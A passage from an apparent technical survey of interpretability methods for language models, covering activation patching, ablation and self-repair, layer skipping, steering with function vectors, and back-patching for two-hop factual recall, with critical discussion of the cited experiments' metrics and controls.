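Patching the same token at successive layers can also show when the rest of the model stops depending on it. In one of Zahedi and colleagues' prompts, the last country was Russia and the model answered "Moscow". They replaced the state at "Russia" with the one from a matching prompt about Japan, one layer at a time. Patching at any layer up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo", but from layer 22 onwards the answer stayed "Moscow".

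The layer where this change happens is called the handoff. After it, the answer depends on the state at the answer position and no longer on the state at the source token. The state at "Russia" may not have lost any information at layer 22. Changing it made no difference because later positions already held the relevant information from it. At around the same depth across 20 pairs of countries, copying the states after the country's name began to work better than copying the state at the name itself.

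Knowing when information reaches the answer position helps in interpreting a lens reading that lacks the answer. In this example, the absence of "Moscow" at the answer position in layer 15 is almost no evidence about whether the model encodes the capital, because the information that determines the answer is still at another token. Its absence at layer 25 is more informative. By then the answer position contains the information needed to produce the answer, so the main remaining possibilities are that the answer is present in a form the lens can't decode or that the last layers have yet to derive it.

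But the handoff doesn't show what information moved. Attention could have copied "Russia" to the later tokens, with the capital computed there, or it could have extracted "Moscow" directly. Patching the answer position with activations from prompts that have the same answer could help distinguish these two cases. The depth of the handoff also varies with the task. In the same model, it came between layers 24 and 25 on a question that required two facts.

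### Choosing an option and finding its letter

In a multiple-choice question, the model has to choose an option and then output its letter. A lens that tracks the letter can miss a choice the model has already made.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used patching to find out which layer carries the answer. One of their questions stated that corn is yellow, asked for its colour, and offered yellow, grey, blue and pink. They ran the same question with the correct option at "A" in one version and "B" in another, and copied the hidden state at the answer position between the versions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions.

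In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was the first layer where patching changed the predicted letter, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. Under the logit lens, the largest increases in the right letter's score came later, at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a few layers to convert the information from layer 24 into higher scores for the letter.

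Moving the correct option changes both its letter and its place in the list, so the state at layer 24 could have carried either. To separate them, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the options in place and replaced the letters with numbers. The decisive layer was then 29. They note that layer 24 may encode the option's place in the list, and layer 29 the symbol attached to that place.

Tests with unusual labels support this. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the lens first showed some probability for A, B, C and D, which appeared nowhere in the prompt, then switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29. Patching promoted the new labels decisively only from that layer onward. If this explanation is right, the letter forms late, after the model has already selected an option. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, the lens did not show the wrong labels first, so this effect seems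 to depend on how familiar the labels are.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice at earlier positions too. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on simple colour questions and on 2,365 elementary and middle-school science questions. Linear probes could identify the winning option in the middle layers at the line break after the last option. At the words that introduce the answer, they could do so only in later layers.

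Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in the same order, and tested the probes again without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the right option but not its new letter. Near the output, they identified the new letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option by its content and later bind it to a letter.

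The patching results complicate the claim that the early choice drives the answer. Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the state that lay along the probes' directions. At the line break after the last option, this had almost no effect on the letter. The effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket just before the letter, where recovery exceeded 1. So the probes can decode the choice at the line break, but the directions they use there don't seem to control the answer on their own. The model may use other directions or reread the options from their tokens.

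Patching the line breaks after individual options had a much larger effect. When Wong and colleagues changed which letter went with the right option, copying the full states at matching options gave a recovery of 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. But this may be another case of the ingredients trap, because those states can carry the pairing between an option and its letter without recording which option the model selects.

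Together, the studies make a good case that a model may have decided on its answer before the letter appears at layer 29. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the evidence for an early decision still comes mostly from probes, while the evidence from Olmo is causal but depends on how one interprets what layer 24 carries. It would make sense for researchers using the logit lens to track the option's position as well as its letter. This could also matter for Nguyen and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that omni-modal models gave the right letter almost no probability even though probes could detect that the question was misleading.

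### Choosing the prompts and the metric

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give three alternatives to "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre finds the components that handle landmarks and recall their locations. Translating the sentence into Italian finds those that represent its language. Asking for the country instead of the city finds those that select which fact to recall. All three tests are valid, but each can identify a different layer for the same original prompt.

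Random noise is a more problematic way to make a target prompt. Meng and colleagues added it to the subject's tokens in the experiments that located factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda repeated that kind of test on 145 pairs of facts, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak was barely noticeable when they replaced the subject with a related one instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

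Part of the difference may come from noise disrupting the model's normal operation. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Nanda examined heads that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by copying "Mary". On ordinary sentences, these heads gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. After noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the answer fully when the patched run used a normal sentence, but only about half of it when the run used noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

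Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLPs together typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects, so a result for a five-layer window can't be assigned to its central layer.

Logit difference is usually the best metric, but it can count damage to the model as recovery. Suppose the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the source run and −4 in the target run. A patch that damages the model so that it favors neither answer gives a difference of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5 even though the patch supplied no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. If "Rome" has fallen and "Paris" has not risen, the recovery is misleading.

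A different weakness of probability is that it is most likely to miss the components that suppress the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. As a result, the probability metric missed a head that works against the right answer, although logit difference detected it.

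### Failed patches and false successes

Lincroft and colleagues interpret an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That is often right, as with Model B, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three other explanations: the copied state may not fit the target's context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on information spread beyond the patched state.

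A patched run mixes states that would never occur together. For example, the answer position may hold information about the Eiffel Tower while every earlier token still refers to the Colosseum. In Wong and colleagues' tests on Llama, copying a full state from an option with the same letter but different content gave a recovery of only 0.178, while changing only the direction the probe used to detect correctness gave 0.747. They attribute the low score to a mismatch between the full state and the surrounding text. In Qwen, the same full patch gave 0.910, so a mismatch evidently matters more in some models than others.

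The direction of the patch matters when a model has backup pathways. Copying a state from the source run into the target run tests whether that state is enough to produce the source's answer. Copying from target to source tests whether the source's answer depends on the state being replaced. Suppose either of two heads can supply "Paris". Patching one head's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", but replacing one head's output in the Eiffel Tower run has no effect because the other head still supplies the answer. If both heads are necessary, patching one into the Colosseum run has no effect, while replacing one in the Eiffel Tower run removes the answer.

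Heimersheim and Nanda warn against assuming that the two directions of patching are symmetric. If a patch fails in one direction, it is worth trying the other before concluding that the answer is somewhere else. Even then, self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disruption, may make an important state look less important than it is.

Patching a single direction has the opposite risk, since it can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has two coordinates and later layers use only the second. The state is (2,0) in the source run and (−2,0) in the target run. Copying the whole state from source to target doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate is zero in both runs.

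Now suppose researchers patch only along the diagonal direction, $w=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's value along it is $\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

$$\big(\sqrt{2}-(-\sqrt{2})\big)\,w=(2,2)$$

The target state becomes (0,2), so later layers read a 2 and the output changes. The patch has turned a difference that had no effect on the output into a signal that neither run contained. Researchers are particularly likely to find such a direction if they search for the one that changes the output most.

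A single-direction patch that works much better than a patch of the full state is a warning sign. Wong and colleagues' scores of 0.747 and 0.178 fit this pattern. Either a dormant route or the mismatch that Wong and colleagues propose could explain the scores, which aren't enough on their own to tell the two explanations apart. Measuring the later activity that the patch produces would help. If that activity also occurs in the ordinary source run, the patch is probably using a normal route. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching unrelated states as a control, to check whether the effect is specific to the answer, and repeating the test on new families of prompts, to check whether it holds beyond those used to find the direction.

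## Ablation and steering: what removing or adding a signal shows

Researchers can also remove a signal from a run, which is called ablation, or add one, which is called steering. The layers after the intervention react to it, so both methods give weaker evidence than they seem to. If removing a component's output changes the answer, the answer may still not have depended on that output in the original run. If adding a vector brings out an answer that the lens never showed, the model may not have held that answer all along.

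### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt.

Suppose an attention head raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 5 after "The Eiffel Tower is in". It raises this difference by 4 on average over many prompts, and lowers it by 2 after "The Colosseum is in". If nothing else changes, zero ablation reduces the difference on the Eiffel Tower prompt by 5, mean ablation reduces it by 1, and resample ablation from the Colosseum prompt reduces it by 7. Most of the 5 logits come from the head's average boost to "Paris", which mean ablation leaves in place. Resample ablation measures the contrast between the two landmarks, so its result depends on the second prompt.

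Zero ablation also gives later layers an input they may never have received in training. The component's average output can be just as unfamiliar if its outputs fall into separate clusters. Resampling uses an output the component does produce but, like patching, combines it with a context it doesn't belong to.

### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

The total effect $T$ of an ablation is the fall in the final logit difference when every later layer responds to the change. The direct effect $D$ is the fall when the later layers' outputs stay as they were. The rest is the indirect effect $I$:

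$$T = D + I$$

In Gao and Gao's experiment on labelled examples, the total effect of the twenty heads was 1.08 nats and the direct effect was 0.39, so the indirect effect was 0.69. Direct logit attribution estimates only the direct effect, $D$.

The indirect effect can also be negative. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a head in a later layer adds nothing unless the first is removed, in which case it adds 2. The first head's direct effect is 3, but its total effect is only 1, because the later head makes up the other 2. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. If it were perfect, the total effect would be zero, even though the first head supplied the whole answer in the ordinary run.

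*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another often compensated. This happened even in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied a lot between prompts.

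Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalization. Suppose the difference before normalization is 6, of which one head supplies 2, and the state's scale is 3, so the reading is 2. Removing the head leaves 4. If the scale also shrinks to 2.5, the reading is 1.6 instead of the 1.33 it would have been at the old scale. The total effect of removing the head (0.4) is then smaller than its direct effect (0.67), even though no other component has changed its output to compensate.

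A small total effect from removing a component is weak evidence that the component didn't matter, because later components can compensate for the loss. Researchers can check for this by recording which later components changed their output, then removing those as well. The problem is smaller near the end of the model, where few layers remain to compensate.

### Skipping layers

Researchers skip a layer by passing its input on unchanged, which is the same as zero-ablating everything the layer adds. Skipping every layer after layer 20 gives the logit-lens reading at layer 20, so to learn more than the lens shows, researchers have to keep the last layers and skip some of the layers before them.

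Suppose a 32-layer model answers "Paris", which the lens first shows at layer 29. Researchers skip layers 21–28 and let 29–32 run. If the model still answers "Paris", the state after layer 20 already held either the answer or enough information for the last four layers to derive it. If the answer disappears, the skipped layers may have computed it, or only translated it into a form that layer 29 could use. The skip may also have given layer 29 an input so unusual that the layer no longer works properly.

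The two toy models from earlier have the same ambiguity. Model A's last layer translates what the answer position already holds, while Model B's last layer copies the answer from another token. Skipping the last layer leaves both with a reading of 0. If an MLP does the translating in A, skipping only the last layer's attention would distinguish the models, because A would still reach 3 and B would stay at 0. Even then, A's state before the last layer might hold only the identity of the tower, not the answer.

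Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite earlier work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers without much loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mathematics did not survive the same treatment, so Csordás and colleagues used mathematical problems for most of their own tests. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For every later layer $k$, they compared what it added in the ordinary run, $F_k$, with what it added after the skip, $\bar F_k$:

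$$\frac{\lVert F_k-\bar F_k\rVert}{\lVert F_k\rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered about as much for the output as the early ones. They conclude that the late layers do important work largely independently of one another.

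A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Tokens therefore seem to get the information they need from other tokens in the first half. The logit lens also began to approach the final prediction around the midpoint.

Replacing a token's state at one layer with an average state from many problems tests when the model stops using that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, on an arithmetic prompt, every token remained important until about the middle of the model, and replacing states after that had little effect. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts, but the second half of the model still showed little sign of using the earlier tokens.

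This result makes Model B's route less likely for a late answer in these models, since the answer position seems to have received the information it needs by about halfway through the layers. It doesn't distinguish translation from late formation. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as refining the prediction, which a layer could do by translating a finished "Paris" or by deriving "Paris" from the tower's identity. They also found that second-half layers mostly add vectors that point the same way as the existing state, which fits the strengthening of something already present, but they note that this measure can miss new content a layer writes at the same time.

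The independence of late layers also has limits. The measure covers the size of a layer's whole contribution, and a change that is small by this measure could still decide between "Paris" and "Rome". Gao and Gao measured a logit difference directly and found that the heads they studied in Qwen3-4B-Base worked mostly through later layers. Their result for Llama-3.2-3B is closer to the findings of Csordás and colleagues.

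### Removing the answer's direction

Instead of removing a component, researchers can remove one direction from the state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used this to check their lens readings of models that write out their reasoning. They count a model as committed to an answer once the logit lens gives the right answer's token a probability above 30%. To test whether the output depends on what the lens reads, they took that token's row of the unembedding, scaled it to length 1 and subtracted it from the state:

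$$\tilde h = h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the answer's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The model then generated a new response, and they counted how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They intervened at four depths. For three pairings of model and task, the table gives the layer with the largest effect:

| Model | Task | Layer | Answers whose correctness changed |
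|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 24 of 28 | 23% of 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ProsQA (planning) | 14 of 28 | 38% of 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | ProsQA (planning) | 55 of 64 | 55% of 20 |

The 32B DeepSeek model also showed a 40% change on MATH-500 at layer 32. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, no setting changed more than 10% of answers. Li and colleagues suggest those answers are spread over many directions.

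They take the results as evidence that the direction the lens reads matters causally, which is plausible, but the percentages overstate the effect of removing it. They tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most, but only $\alpha=1$ removes the direction. If the state's component along the direction is 2, a strength of 1 reduces it to 0, a strength of 3 turns it into −4, and a strength of 10 turns it into −18. The last two push hard against the answer, which is closer to steering than to ablation.

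If the component starts out negative, the same formula pushes the state towards the answer's token. That could explain some odd outputs from the 32B model at layer 55, the setting with the 55% result. One output broke down into repeating a fragment of the answer endlessly. Some of the changes in correctness may therefore come from general damage. Testing random directions at the same strengths would show how many do, but the description of the experiment doesn't mention any. The 55% represents only eleven questions.

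A token's unembedding row includes components it shares with other tokens' rows, so subtracting it can affect many words at once. The difference between the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" would be a cleaner direction to remove. But if the answer lies in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't convert to logits, removing either direction may leave it intact, so a null result can't show that the state lacks the answer.

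Li and colleagues also claim that the logit lens is a conservative estimator of commitment, meaning that it rarely shows commitment where there is none. They compared it with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt for the model to decode, on 8,864 reasoning steps. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. On the rest, only Patchscopes found the answer. At the final layer, the lens alone found it on 1.5% of steps.

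The comparison supports the claim about false alarms, but it makes a blank reading weaker evidence that the answer is absent. If Patchscopes is right, the logit lens missed the answer on nearly a quarter of all steps. But Patchscopes could be wrong on many of those steps, because the model may derive the answer after the hidden state is inserted. A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four settings, but it uses the same unembedding, so it could miss the same answers.

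Li and colleagues infer that their measure of alignment, the share of steps on which commitment and the written answer coincide, is a lower bound. This doesn't follow, because the measure can be too high when the lens detects a commitment late. Suppose a model settles on its answer at step 2 and writes it at step 6, but the lens misses the commitment until step 6. Steps 2–5 then count as agreement because neither the lens nor the text shows the answer, even though the model has already settled on it.

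### Steering with function vectors

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether steering can bring out answers that the lens doesn't show. He used function vectors, which he calculated as the average difference between the model's states on two kinds of prompt:

$$v_\ell = \mathrm{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big)-\mathrm{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{without}}\big)$$

For instance, 15 prompts might each list five countries with their capitals before naming another country, and 15 more might name only the country. Nadaf added the resulting vector, at various strengths, to the answer position of new prompts without examples. He tested twelve tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals and the typical colours of objects, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

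He then sorted the 72 combinations of task and model by whether the lens and steering succeeded. The lens succeeded if the first token of the right answer was in its top ten for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. Steering succeeded if more than 10% of steered answers were right.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found that steering could produce answers that the lens couldn't read. These cases were more common than the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right answer 88% of the time with the best prompt wording, although the lens's top ten never included more than 5.6% of the right answers.

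The three reverse cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Two come from a task in which the model must reverse the sentiment of a phrase. For this task, Nadaf scored the lens on whether the state leaned towards positive or negative words, so guessing would score about 50%, far above the 10% threshold for counting as readable. One of the two cases counted as readable at 41.7%, which is below chance for two balanced classes.

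In Nadaf's summary, steering worked best at layers 2–8 and the lens succeeded at layers 28–32, but the early range fits some tasks, such as capitals, better than others. Averaged over tasks, the best steering layer was about 11 to 13 in the 32-layer Llama and Mistral models and 21 in the 42-layer Gemma models. For plurals in Llama-3.1-8B, the best steering layer averaged 8, and the answers first appeared in the lens readings at layer 24.

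Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for computing an answer, not the answer itself. The same vector produces Tokyo for Japan and Paris for France, so it can't contain either capital. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the vectors, he mostly got meaningless fragments, even for vectors that produced the right answer over 90% of the time.

### Did the unsteered run hold the answer?

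If the steering vector encodes an instruction, we learn little about the unsteered run when adding the vector produces the right answer. Suppose a state has one coordinate for the country and one for the task, and the last layer adds their product to the right capital's logit. The unsteered state is (3,0), so the product is 0. Steering adds (0,1), and the product becomes 3. The unsteered state contained the country but not the capital, and the last layer computed the capital only because the vector supplied the task.

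Nadaf's own figures suggest that this often happened, because the lens results come from unsteered runs and the models rarely answered correctly without steering. These are the ten cases where steering worked and the lens did not:

| Model | Task | Right without steering | In the lens's top ten | Right with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Capital | 8% | 5.6% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First letter | 17% | 0.0% | 46% |
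| Llama-3.1-8B | Object's colour | 3% | 2.4% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Category | 4% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | First letter | 27% | 4.7% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | First letter | 41% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Object's colour | 6% | 5.9% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Capital | 2% | 5.6% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Object's colour | 2% | 7.1% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Synonym | 9% | 9.1% | 44% |

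In seven of the ten, the unsteered model was right less than 10% of the time. If those runs never formed the answer, their readings should be blank. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B named 84% of capitals correctly, so it had learned the capitals. Without examples, it evidently didn't apply that knowledge to the prompt.

The other three cases involve first letters, which the two tests score differently. Steered and unsteered answers counted as right if the letter appeared anywhere in the first three generated tokens, while the lens test covered only the next token. Three tokens of ordinary text contain many letters, so some matches may be accidental. A model that writes a quotation mark before the letter would also pass the first test and fail the second.

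A similar mismatch may affect the results for capitals. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs of Llama-3.1-8B, and the right capital's first token was in the top ten at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output, so a low figure there can't be explained by the answer being in a form the lens can't read. Unless this test used much weaker steering, the model must often have written something else before the capital, or the measurement must have tracked the wrong version of the token, such as "Paris" without its leading space.

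In Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering raised the lens's success on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf takes the contrast with Llama as evidence that function vectors work differently in the two families. The Mistral result also fits a simpler explanation, that the lens rarely found the answer without steering because the answer formed only once the vector had supplied the task.

### What Nadaf's stronger decoders add

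Nadaf tried to rule out a hidden answer with two further readouts of the unsteered runs. The first was a restricted tuned lens that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and adds a constant. It rescued only one of 14 cases, raising first letters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 4.7% to 12.8%. (This analysis counts 14 unreadable but steerable cases where the main one counts ten.)

Such a translator can't move information from one coordinate to another, so it would fail even on Model A, where the answer is in the second coordinate and the unembedding reads the first. This restriction makes its failure a weaker negative result, not a stronger one as Nadaf argues, because a more limited readout is more likely to miss an answer that is present.

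The second readout was a nonlinear probe trained to predict the answer's first token. He tested it on inputs it hadn't seen in training and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. To count as a success, the probe had to place the right token in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by 5 points. It succeeded in five of the ten cases. The clearest success was on first letters in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where the probe reached 91.2% at layer 38 and the control reached 34.6%.

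Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder he tried. Three of them concern colours, with only about eight to choose from. Any probe that has learned which words are colours can rank nearly all of them in its top ten, so the real probe and the control both scored above 80%. The test therefore can't show whether the states contained the right colour.

The probe could also miss answers that were present. For capitals in Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens had 93.3% of the right answers in its top ten, while the probe had none. This is probably because Nadaf tested the probe on countries left out of its training, so it had never had to predict their capitals. Its failure to find an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer was absent.

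A fairer test of hiding would use only prompts that the unsteered model answers correctly, and would score the lens and the output on the same token. If the lens still missed the answer in the middle layers, researchers could average the states from several prompts with the same answer and patch in the average to test whether the answer was there.

### When too few layers remain

Steering can also fail with a signal that the model could use. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as "dust" or "trumpets", to the states of one sentence out of ten. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which sentence contained the injected thought. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 65% at layer 4 and fell to chance beyond layer 8.

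In another test, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its accuracy reached 83% at layer 3 but averaged 47% at layers 15–30. Guessing would give 50%.

To name the right sentence, the model has to carry the disturbance from that sentence to the answer position, compare it with the other sentences and convert the result into a number. Hahami and colleagues argue that a late injection leaves too few layers for this. Csordás and colleagues provide supporting evidence, finding that changes to earlier tokens in the second half of a model barely affect later tokens.

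The lack of remaining layers may be only part of the explanation. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the chosen strength. The residual stream grows with depth, so an injection of the same strength disturbs it proportionally less at layer 20 than at layer 2. They also report that the model tends to recover from a disturbance over subsequent layers. Scaling each injection to the size of the residual stream at its layer would help separate these causes.

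A simpler version of the task shows why steering needs a control question. When asked whether it had detected an injected thought, the model seemed to be right 97.3% of the time at layer 0 with the strongest injection. But the injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question. It shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

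The same concern applies to a missing "Paris". Adding the identity of the Eiffel Tower at layer 27 of a 28-layer model may do nothing, because only one layer remains to recall the city. Adding the unembedding direction for "Paris" can work even there, because it raises the token's score without further computation. If adding the tower's identity works only up to layer 18, while adding the "Paris" direction works at every layer, the model probably needs some of the layers after 18 to get from the tower to the city. The failure at layer 27 would then show that the model can use the signal but received it too late.

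## Answers that need more layers or more written steps

If answering takes two steps, a signal can also arrive too late without any intervention. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the intermediate answer, Texas, the bridge entity. Models often answer each step correctly as a separate question but fail the combined one.

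One explanation is that only some layers can recall a given fact. Suppose only layer 2 of a four-layer model can recall a state's capital. If layer 1 produces "Texas", layer 2 can supply "Austin". If "Texas" forms only in layer 3, layer 4 can't supply the capital. "Austin" is then absent from the run, even though the model has learned the facts needed for both steps. A lens reading would not show "Austin", just as it wouldn't for a model that had never learned the capital of Texas.

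### Finding the bridge entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation on six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They built 82,020 queries from the public database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they dropped queries it could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may associate her with the song directly. They then compared the queries each model answered correctly with those it failed despite answering each step correctly on its own.

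To find the bridge with Patchscopes, they took the state at the end of the first step, here the token "Imagine", from every layer and inserted it at every layer of a prompt that elicits a short description. They sampled three texts each time and counted the bridge as present if any text was about John Lennon. It was present in 41–78% of queries. In the five smaller models, which have 32–40 layers, it first appeared at layers 5–12 on average. The final answer appeared at the last token at layers 13–18.

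The order fits a two-step process, but the evidence that models resolve the bridge later in failed queries is weak. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and layer 8.9 in successes. The delay was smaller in three other models, and in two others the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

Biran and colleagues also looked for the layer at which information from the first step reaches the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two. In LLaMA 3 8B, this layer was 7.5 on average in failures and 10.2 in successes. In failures, the information may have moved before the bridge had formed, but the gap could also reflect different criteria for detecting the transfer. Blocking had to remove the right answer in successes, while any change in the generated text counted in failures, and this looser criterion could make the transfer look earlier.

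### Back-patching

To test whether lateness causes the failures, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They ran a failed query and saved one token's state after a later layer, such as layer 20. They then reran the query, replaced that token's state after an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved state, and let the model continue. Layers 9–20 therefore processed the token a second time, starting from a state that might already contain "John Lennon".

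They counted a query as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer:

| Model | Layers | Failed queries | Repaired at the end of the first step | Repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
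| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These rates show what back-patching could achieve if someone knew the best pair of layers for every query. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. As an illustration, if each of 496 pairs had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 63% of failures would count as repaired, though real pairs aren't independent. The right answer may often be a close second in a failed run, in which case many kinds of disturbance could make it the top prediction. Inserting states from unrelated queries would show how often that happens, but the paper describes no such control.

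Back-patching also kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but here too a query counted as a success if just one pair of layers left its answer correct. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching the end of the first step succeeded more often with states from lower layers, where the bridge forms, and never when the state was inserted near the top. A state seems to need many layers after it to produce the answer.

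### A late answer or extra computation

Moving a state from layer 20 to layer 8 of a 32-layer model lets it pass through 44 layers in total, 20 in the first run and 24 in the second. If the model then answers correctly, the answer may depend on computation that the original run never performed. This result shows that the late state was enough to produce the answer after another pass through the middle layers, but not that the answer was already forming in the original run or that a few more layers at the top would have completed it.

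Some failed runs may have contained the correct answer. Patchscopes found it at the last token in 33–65% of failures. In those runs, back-patching may have strengthened an answer that later layers would otherwise have overridden. But Patchscopes could also have derived the answer itself instead of reading it from the failed run.

*Back Attention* (2025) describes a related repair that lets lower layers attend to higher-layer states from a completed run before the model runs again. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned faster than an ordinary one-layer transformer, and so did an ordinary two-layer transformer. This would be expected if feeding states back acts as extra depth.

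Models can also fail for reasons other than a shortage of depth. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. It saw every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop examples. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, and otherwise stayed near chance. The logit lens showed the bridge by layer 5. For single facts, Zhang and colleagues could closely approximate everything above that layer with one matrix. The upper layers apparently only passed a finished answer to the output, so training had never required them to recall a fact the model saw only on its own.

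Two changes greatly improved accuracy on the failed questions. One trained the upper layers on the missing single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The other made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so both halves could recall the same facts. Neither change added layers to the eight-layer model, so the failures seem to have come from what the upper layers could recall rather than from the number of layers. This supports the explanation Biran and colleagues proposed, though a model trained only on invented facts may distribute facts differently from a large language model.

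### Repairs with the layers fixed in advance

If the layers are fixed before the test, the results can't benefit from choosing the best pair for each query. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the two layers five apart and found the highest accuracy with source layers 10–12, which suggests that the choice of layers matters even when the distance between them is constant.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested back-patching with fixed ranges of layers on models that take images. Such a model may recognise a glacier in a photograph only in its middle layers, after the early layers that would recall its country. Of 14 models, 11 answered factual questions less accurately from an image than their language backbone did from the entity's name. For each of three models in the LLaVA family, the researchers selected 100 questions that only the backbone had answered correctly.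 Back-patching corrected 13% of the answers on average, far below the 32–66% that Biran and colleagues reported. The models and questions differ, but the gap is consistent with the concern that choosing the best pair of layers inflates the rate.

Venhoff and colleagues had more success with another intervention. They gave the backbone the entity's name as text, then copied the outputs of its early MLPs into the image model. This repaired 35% of failures when they selected the token positions with a scoring method and 16% when they used random positions. The result is good evidence that the image models lacked something the early MLPs normally provide. But those outputs can already include facts about the entity, possibly even the answer, so the repair doesn't show that the image model only needed more layers.

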